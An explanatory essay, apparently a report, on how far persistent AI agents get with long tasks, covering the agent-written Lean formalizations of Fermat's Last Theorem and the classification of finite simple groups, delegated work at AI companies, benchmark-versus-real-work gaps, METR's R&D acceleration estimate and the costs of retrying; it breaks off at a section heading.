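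The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announces a complete Lean version by the company's agents and staff. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and show the plan they gave the agents at the start.

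| | Fermat, August 2026 | Fermat, later run | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | about 1.9 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Help at the start | Lean's mathematics library; 106 files adapted from earlier projects | the library; 60 statements to prove and their definitions; a one-sentence outline; 47 proved lemmas | a plan with 108 milestones |
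| Human direction during the run | occasional comments on priorities | none, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left | engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

The August run used about 6 billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. The later run used a third as many, or about 2 million per agent. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 28,700 hours in total, which is more than three years, but each worked for only about 29 hours.

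### Dividing the work

In the August run, the agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in the paper *Prove2Me* with a theorem about cubes. If you choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, if you choose five of an ordinary cube's eight corners, at least one of them has two or more chosen neighbours.

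An agent first writes a proof that relies on a few smaller statements, which may not have been proved yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. Each smaller statement becomes a separate task, which another agent can prove or divide further without loading the rest of the project. Once all of them are proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved. In the Fermat run, an agent proved the last open statement at about 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

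Dividing a project into parts also lets an agent fix a mistake by redoing only the faulty part. Suppose a project has 1,000 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the result, a single pass has practically no chance of success. But if a checker rejects each faulty part and the agent tries that part again, the project takes only about 1,111 attempts on average. With a 10% success rate, it takes 10,000 on average. A lower success rate means more attempts, but the agent can still finish the project as long as every part has some chance of success.

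More agents can shorten the project only up to a point, because some parts have to wait for others. The agents also have to keep track of one another's work. Several early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the platform. Those attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in other long formalizations, where statements gradually change and a repair in one place damages work elsewhere.

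Prove2Me helped by keeping a graph of the statements and their dependencies, so an agent could look up which tasks were ready instead of remembering the whole project. This suits current agents well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when working as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

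In the later run, the team had more ordinary tools. One lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them. Each also had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. According to Martin, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

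### Checking the parts and the whole

Agents can't prove a false statement however many times they try, so the August agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, according to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument. Another worked out a specific case and found a counterexample before any agent had spent time on a proof. On the ninth day, the agents found and corrected a false statement, then proved the whole branch that depended on it in less than three hours.

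These reviews saved effort, but Lean checked the result, so the proof's correctness did not depend on them. This check matters in a project with 29,511 theorems, where even very rare errors would accumulate.

Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, so Anthropic also had to check that the parts fitted together. Its team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single project. The team also ran two outside tools. One confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's core checker. The other, nanoda, an independent reimplementation of that checker, accepted every part of the proof.

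The independent check was worthwhile because Lean can have bugs, and a checker that other people wrote separately is less likely to have the same ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short false proof that Lean displayed as correct. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

A proof checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Prove2Me therefore has people review the main theorem, its definitions and the important milestones, but not the thousands of statements in between. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, but the classification of finite simple groups has to define 18 infinite families of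 groups and 26 exceptions, so people have much more to review.

Dividing the proof into isolated parts also made it hard to reuse. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic includes in the timeline, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. A mathematical library has to avoid this kind of duplication. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry as a single library that other proofs can use.

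### Persistence, a better model or human help?

All three teams had human proofs to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalize part of a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He compiled and checked the August proof, and writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it faithfully follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics. The agents still had to fill in a huge amount of detail and build large areas of number theory that Lean's library lacked, but they did not have to discover the central ideas. Their success is therefore weak evidence that persistence alone would solve an open problem.

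Persistence helped by letting agents build on earlier work. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that the team had estimated would take weeks. The agent said this was mostly because a proof it had written the previous Friday already contained the difficult part. But persistence was not enough in the early attempts, which failed even though their agents made progress at first. The project succeeded only after Anthropic changed the harness.

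People contributed little to the August proof. They wrote the one-line goal in Lean and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics. The later run had no such guidance, yet it finished about nine times as fast and used a third of the output tokens.

The later team had a newer model, but it also had far more agents and a better starting point, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. The 60 statements gave the team a route to the theorem, and 47 lemmas already had proofs. The August agents had to choose their own intermediate statements, some of which were false. The later run does show that a strong model with a good plan can manage without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction.

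In smaller projects, Chen and colleagues say they also can't separate the effect of better models from that of their platform, Prove2Me. An earlier team formalized a combinatorics textbook in a week with 30,000 agents, which wrote 130,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents using newer models wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook in 13 days, on two consumer subscriptions. The costs are not directly comparable, and one book may have been harder than the other. To separate the effects of the models and the platform, the researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only the harness.

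A comparison with a single agent working alone would also be useful, but Anthropic reports none for the August run. One agent would need more than three years to match the later team's hours, so a smaller theorem would make a better test.

People were much more involved in translating the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The translation exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most serious concerning the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says that a key claim in the 1986 proof was false. The Axiom team repaired the gap by proving a new theorem with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon, building on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. Because the agents had help from leading experts where they had no complete proof to follow, it is hard to say what they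 could have done by themselves.

### Software with a clear specification

In the Planned Obsolescence essay that discusses Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, Cotra also describes larger software projects. By February 2026, agents had ported a very large game and written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. Any of these would take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons seemed to imply. Cotra thinks the horizon for extremely well-specified software tasks was already more than 100 hours.

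One reason is that very long projects are often easier to divide than short ones. If several people tried to fix a single failing test, each would need to know exactly what the others had just done. A month-long project, however, can have a design document and separate components. Cotra suggests that many projects lasting months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size.

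Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because someone has to divide the project well enough that nobody needs to understand the whole. For a six-month project, this division alone might take two months. The later Fermat team started with much of this planning done. Such projects don't refute METR's measurements, because those cover less precisely specified tasks.

Agents building compilers and browsers also benefit from the good ones that already exist. An agent can compile the same C program with its own compiler and an established one, then compare the results. Its training data may also have included the source code of existing compilers. Cotra does not compare these projects with single runs or separate the agents' contribution from that of the people who set them up, so the projects are better evidence of what agents can produce than of why they succeeded.

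Hobbyists have used a similar check to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the work suits agents because they can automatically compare their version with the original. The original also shows exactly what the program should do, so the work requires much less judgment than designing a new game.

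## Do the gains carry over to ordinary work?

Agents have had most of their clear successes on work that could be checked with a test, a proof checker or a detailed specification, and most paid work is harder to check. A hobbyist rebuilding an old video game can compare each new version with the original, but someone trying to find out why a product is losing customers has no such reference.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

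In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that AI models beat experts on most exam-style problems, but agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. Agents have improved a lot since then, but benchmarks still differ from jobs.

A benchmark task has to define success well enough for someone to grade it, but people at work leave much of what they want unsaid. A manager who asks for a quick comparison of two methods may expect a chart that fits on one slide, last month's data and no changes to the shared code. Persistence won't help an agent that guesses these expectations wrong, because all its attempts will pursue the wrong goal. Similarly, when Google DeepMind's agent worked on the Erdős problems, 50 of its correct answers were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask.

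Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as why the team abandoned an approach last year. An agent can learn some of this from notes, but only if somebody writes them. Epoch AI points out that adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

Feedback in ordinary work is often slow. An agent can try hundreds of ideas in a day if each test takes a minute, but only five in ten days if each idea needs a two-day experiment. Sometimes there is no feedback at all, and the agent has to judge its own work, which agents have done poorly in studies.

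Finally, ordinary work involves other people. They have to approve things, they disagree about what they want, and they change shared files while the agent is working.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The best public data on delegated work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers the company's own research staff. They give coding agents tasks ranging from fixing bugs to monitoring experiments. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

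Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to correct or redirect the agent at least once. So agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length alone, whatever the overall success rate.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) reported that agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. This is fast progress on real work, but researchers should still expect to get involved in slightly more than half of such tasks.

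The average success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks is a poor guide to any particular task, because results vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. One likely reason is that a training run produces steady measurements for an agent to read, while a change to inference code can pass simple tests and still be slow or wrong under real conditions.

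OpenAI's other evidence suggests that agents save people effort. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and attendance fell at several teams' help sessions. One of those teams ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

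### How the grading and the choice of tasks affect the figures

There were too many of these sessions to read by hand, so for the September figures OpenAI used an agentic classifier, a model that examines the record of a session and judges how it turned out. The classifier also estimated how long each task would take a person. OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better than they are. Tasks with clear outcomes tend to be ones that somebody can check, and agents do better on such tasks. Suppose the classifier can judge 60 tasks out of 100, and agents finished 46% of those 60 unaided. If they finished only 20% of the other 40, the true rate would be about 36%. The size of this effect is unknown, because OpenAI is also unsure how the excluded tasks turned out.

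The other problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. For example, an agent might succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, it succeeds half the time. If they notice the pattern and make monitoring 80% of what they delegate, its success rate rises to 68% even though the agent hasn't improved.

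Researchers who trust a new model may hand it harder jobs, which lowers the success rate and hides an improvement. OpenAI's staff did delegate more complex work over the year, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved. Measuring the improvement would require giving each new model the same set of ordinary tasks.

Anthropic has published higher figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies drew their tasks from different work and sorted them differently, so this doesn't show that Claude is better than OpenAI's models. It does suggest that agents can succeed despite vague instructions, at least in coding. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but it acknowledges in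 *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

### Google's figures

Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. According to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), engineers who used it submitted over 35% more code written with agents, while rollbacks, which undo a faulty change, fell by nearly a third. If the rollback figure is a count rather than a rate, the share of submissions that had to be undone roughly halved. The drop in rollbacks makes this better evidence of useful work than an increase in code alone.

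Google's Chrome team also used Argon to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from a folder of about 6 million lines of old code. This took weeks instead of months. The job was huge but well specified, because the reorganised browser has to behave like the old one.

Google's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), nevertheless finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents are automating some components, but people remain involved. These findings are compatible because if writing code takes a quarter of a project's time and agents make it twice as fast, the whole project takes only 12.5% less time.

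### Are real tasks tens of times harder?

Benchmark results suggest that agents should do much better than this. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such numbers badly mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, then compares it with the length that benchmark trends imply. The table shows how many times larger the benchmark-based figure is.

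| Compared with | OpenAI's internal tasks | Google's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid automation | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row uses a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives real horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

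The 26.7 hours that Naam uses for comparison is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. The reconstruction converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find. The result looks high. METR's longest measured horizon is about 27 hours at 50% success, and for earlier models the 80% horizon was roughly a tenth to a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio would put the 80% horizon at roughly three to six hours, which is still about 13 to 30 times as long as 12 minutes.

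The gap also depends on the success rate at which the time horizons are compared. Drawing METR's usual curve through Naam's 12-minute horizon at 80% success and OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The calculation is rough, but a gap of 10 to 30 times seems easier to defend than one of 133 times.

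One of the three objections Naam considers is that the ECI may be a poor basis for comparison. The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the ECI, but it tests a forecast made in 2025 and doesn't show whether METR's measurements are right.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Most of the difference between the first and last rows of the table comes from comparing OpenAI's and Google's staff with users of a stronger model. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would settle the matter. Even without Anthropic, the gap for the same model is at least 33 times.

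The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is the most interesting because impossible tasks make high success rates much harder to reach. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a result that is actually correct, or to use data it isn't allowed to open. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of three hours on tasks that can be done. Its 80% horizon is then 58 minutes. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, its 50% horizon falls only to about 2 hours 18 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to 16 minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

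Impossible tasks could explain a good deal of the gap, because benchmark designers try to remove them. They don't explain the slow growth that Naam describes, because in this model a fixed share of impossible tasks shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth could be slow because researchers delegate harder work each month. From a manager's point of view, handling impossible requests is part of the job, and a good employee comes back after ten minutes to say, for example, that the data are missing.

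The human times also differ. METR times people new to a project, and in its 2025 work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the job would take a researcher who already knows the code, an hour in OpenAI's data could correspond to five or more hours in METR's. This alone might explain much of a thirteenfold gap. But it would also confirm Naam's practical point, because the person an agent would replace or assist usually knows the code.

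### Office tasks and freelance projects

Results from outside tests vary widely with how much of a job the tests include. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take an average of about seven hours, and others compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At first, the best model equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

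The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released a month after GDPval, tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and the best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects.

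Both results date from autumn 2025, so improvement over time can't explain why one is nearly twenty times the other. GDPval gives the model the files and instructions it needs and asks for one document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects are longer, and many require a set of visual files that fit together. Agents often handed in incomplete or damaged work. An agent that can't properly watch the animation it has made will also struggle to correct it, however many hours it has.

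The 2.5% figure is much too old to describe current agents, whose time horizons have since grown many times over. But the contrast still shows that a high benchmark score on well-packaged office tasks did not mean agents could do whole projects, even when professionals had written and graded the tasks.

### Do agents make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

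METR (2025) then ran an agent by itself on a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was ready to merge. It lacked documentation, tests or proper code style, which the maintainers cared about but the automatic tests didn't check.

These tools are now very old, and METR repeated the trial with newer ones. In its February update (METR, 2026), programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

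The true gain was probably larger, because the tasks left in the trial were the ones where AI mattered least. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. As agents improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, so this problem would be much worse in a randomised trial of the agents of late 2026.

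The trials' finding that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them still applies. METR raised this problem in May when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

### Judgment without fast feedback

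In its November update, METR also tested models on work that can't be checked automatically. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks lack most of what makes persistence effective. An agent can write 50 evaluations as easily as one, but it can't run a program to find out which would teach a METR researcher something new. The same difficulty limits reinforcement learning, which has improved models most in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to appear.

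Models are improving here too. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be set below what they would find useful. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. People have to score the work, so there are fewer results, and experts can disagree about what is good.

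### Is AI research itself going faster?

Agents that were useful only on benchmarks would do little to speed up the companies that build them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

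METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

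METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. That would be a large practical effect, and it would mean that agents are helping with AI research as a whole, including its messy parts. But the 80% is a judgment, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

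Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it said much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

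*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account of the speed-up from AI with its less cautious private one. In the public version, from August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put it below a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

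The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and takes this as a sign that very little time remains. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026) is less sure. In *Updates from METR report*, he argues that a doubling without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the view that extra labour is nearly worthless unless computing power grows just as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

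The assessment has a more basic limit as evidence about ordinary work because it measures research by how fast benchmark scores rise on well-specified tasks. It therefore shows agents helping to produce models that are better at the kind of task agents already do best. AI companies are also unusually well suited to using agents because their staff know the tools, most of their work is in code, and their experiments usually produce numerical results. Insurers and hospitals have fewer of these advantages.

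### Evaluating one real project at a time

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, proposed "open-world evaluations" with colleagues in 2026. Researchers give an agent a long, messy task in the real world and closely study what it did, instead of computing a score over hundreds of tasks. Kapoor and his colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, because tasks that suit automatic grading are easy to train for, and can also understate them, because small budgets and short limits hide what a persistent agent could do.

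In the first of these evaluations, the researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to deal with accounts, forms and a review process that were not designed for a test. It succeeded with one manual intervention, which they considered avoidable.

One project can't establish a success rate, because one success in one trial is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any rate above 2.5%. But the record shows exactly where a person had to step in and whether better preparation would have made that unnecessary, which OpenAI's percentages don't include. It can also reveal an ability before agents are reliable enough for that ability to appear in company-wide data.

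## When is persistence too expensive or impossible?

Every extra attempt uses tokens, and somebody or something has to check the result. Whether another attempt is worth making depends on the price of an attempt (a), the price of checking it (v) and its chance of success (p).

Suppose attempts are independent and p stays the same. Let N be the average number of attempts until one succeeds. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the agent where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs a + v, and therefore

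expected price of a success = (a + v) / p

The table applies this to a weak model and a strong one.

| Model | Price of an attempt | Chance of success | Price per success, free checks | Price per success, $1 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $0.10 | 5% | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| Strong | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 | $3.75 |

The weak model is slightly cheaper if checks are free. But a person checking its work has to read 20 attempts, on average, to find a good one, compared with 1.25 from the strong model. The weak model becomes more expensive once a check costs more than 2.7 cents, which pays for less than two seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. Many cheap retries therefore make sense mainly when software does the checking, and only if the software rarely accepts wrong answers.

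A cost estimate based on an average success rate can also miss most of the cost. Suppose the weak model has a 9% chance on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, for an average of 5%. It needs about 11 attempts on average for each of the easier tasks and 100 for each of the harder ones. If checks are free, a success therefore costs $5.56, compared with $2 if every task had a 5% chance. A limit of 20 attempts per task would reduce this to $2.68, but the model would solve only about half of the tasks.

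### Falling prices

Attempts are quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

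Other estimates vary. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) puts the fall at 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures for "cost-of-pass" (the formula above without the checking), which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Some of the fall may not last. In a comment on the Epoch AI article, Nils Lehr asks how the figures would change if they included AI companies' losses, since investors are in effect paying part of users' bills.

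Human checking doesn't get cheaper nearly this fast. If both models in the example became 13 times cheaper and a check still cost $1, the cost per success would fall from $22 to $20.15 for the weak model and from $3.75 to $1.44 for the strong one. Even if tokens were free, checking would still cost $20 per success for the weak model.

### What companies spend

Tokens have become cheaper, but bills haven't shrunk because people use many more of them. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The median had been near zero in February, according to the programmer Willison (2026). By October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen puts the top researchers at up to $23,000. The rise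 from August to October fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

OpenAI doesn't pay list price for the tokens its researchers use, because it sells them, but other companies have to buy theirs. According to the technology news site ITPro, Uber encouraged staff to use as much AI as they could, spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and then introduced caps.

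Comparing this with the cost of people is harder. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing the $2,400 median by that figure gives about $420 for eight hours of agent time, or $53 an hour. The true average is probably higher, because a few heavy users spend far more than the median. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, since the agent may use it to rerun a failed test, for example.

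OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. This suggests that they find agents very valuable, but the question was hypothetical.

The comparison also depends on the budget, since agents may make fast progress at first and then stall. Suppose an agent makes a program 5% faster for $100 but needs another $900 to gain one more percentage point, while an engineer charges $150 per point. The cheapest plan is to use the agent for the first $100 and then switch to the engineer, which a comparison of their total costs at $1,000 would miss.

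### Do longer horizons cost more to reach?

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, has argued that the cost of reaching longer time horizons is rising. Reinforcement learning tends to produce models that reason at greater length, so newer models may complete longer tasks partly through longer, more expensive reasoning. If an agent's horizon grew from two hours to eight while the price of a run grew from $10 to $80, the price per hour of human work would have doubled. A chart of horizons would show a fourfold improvement, but agents would have become less cost-competitive with people on the longest tasks they could do.

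Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that this kind of training increases the computation models use, but thinks Ord underestimates how quickly costs fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which describes his reply, the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

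Ord and Denain could both be right, because the hardest task an agent can do may get more expensive each year while last year's hardest task gets much cheaper. Roodman and Bye's data support Denain on how long the high prices last. They found that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. But their benchmarks are exam questions and games, which take relatively few tokens, and the prices of long agent runs may not follow the same pattern. Ord's concern still matters to anyone who takes a new time horizon to be the length of job an agent can already do for less than a person would charge.

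### Agents that misjudge their budgets

An agent could save a lot of money by giving up on hopeless tasks early. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell when to give up. They recorded each model's runs on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. Then they replayed each run to the same model, one step at a time, and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

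In all four settings, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and typically rated it infeasible only in the last fifth. Success at the task did not reliably predict accurate estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired the most software bugs (71.9%), but its estimated range contained the true amount only 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which repaired 57.8% of the bugs.

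Even these poor estimates were useful for deciding when to stop. Ending a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For example, if a run costs $1 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average. Saving half the tokens in failed runs while losing three percentage points of success would reduce that to about $1.60. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its predicted cost ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

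### Building a cheaper tool

When a job consists of millions of similar questions, even one model call per question can be too expensive, let alone several. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested whether agents could instead build a cheap program or train a small model to do the work. One of the three jobs was to judge how well the product matched the shopper's search in each of 2.62 million pairs. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every pair would have cost an estimated $17,273. Working as an agent, the same model built a tool that did the whole job for $26.28. The tool scored 0.499, compared with 0.609 for the model itself. At those prices, the tool is the cheaper option for jobs of more than about 4,000 pairs, provided the buyer can accept the lower quality.

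Most attempts were less successful. Ten models each did every job twice, with ten hours and 5 million tokens per run. In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to label examples and then trained a small model on them. More expensive runs did not guarantee a better tool. On a scale from 0 (uninformative answers) to 1 (perfect answers), Opus 5 averaged 0.421 at $29.02 a run, while GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 0.387 at $0.81.

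An agent with a fixed budget can do poorly by settling for a crude tool while much of the budget remains, or by running out before it writes its answers. In these tests, the harness ended a run when its time or tokens ran out and replaced missing answers with uninformative ones. GPT 5.6 Sol spent $11.65 a run on a task that involved detecting AI-written text and scored 0.500, the same score it would have received for submitting nothing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite spent 22 cents a run across the three tasks and averaged 0.050, but the model is so cheap that its low spending doesn't prove it stopped early. The agents could check their remaining time and tokens at any point, so not knowing the limits doesn't explain the poor results.

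### Tasks that allow no second try

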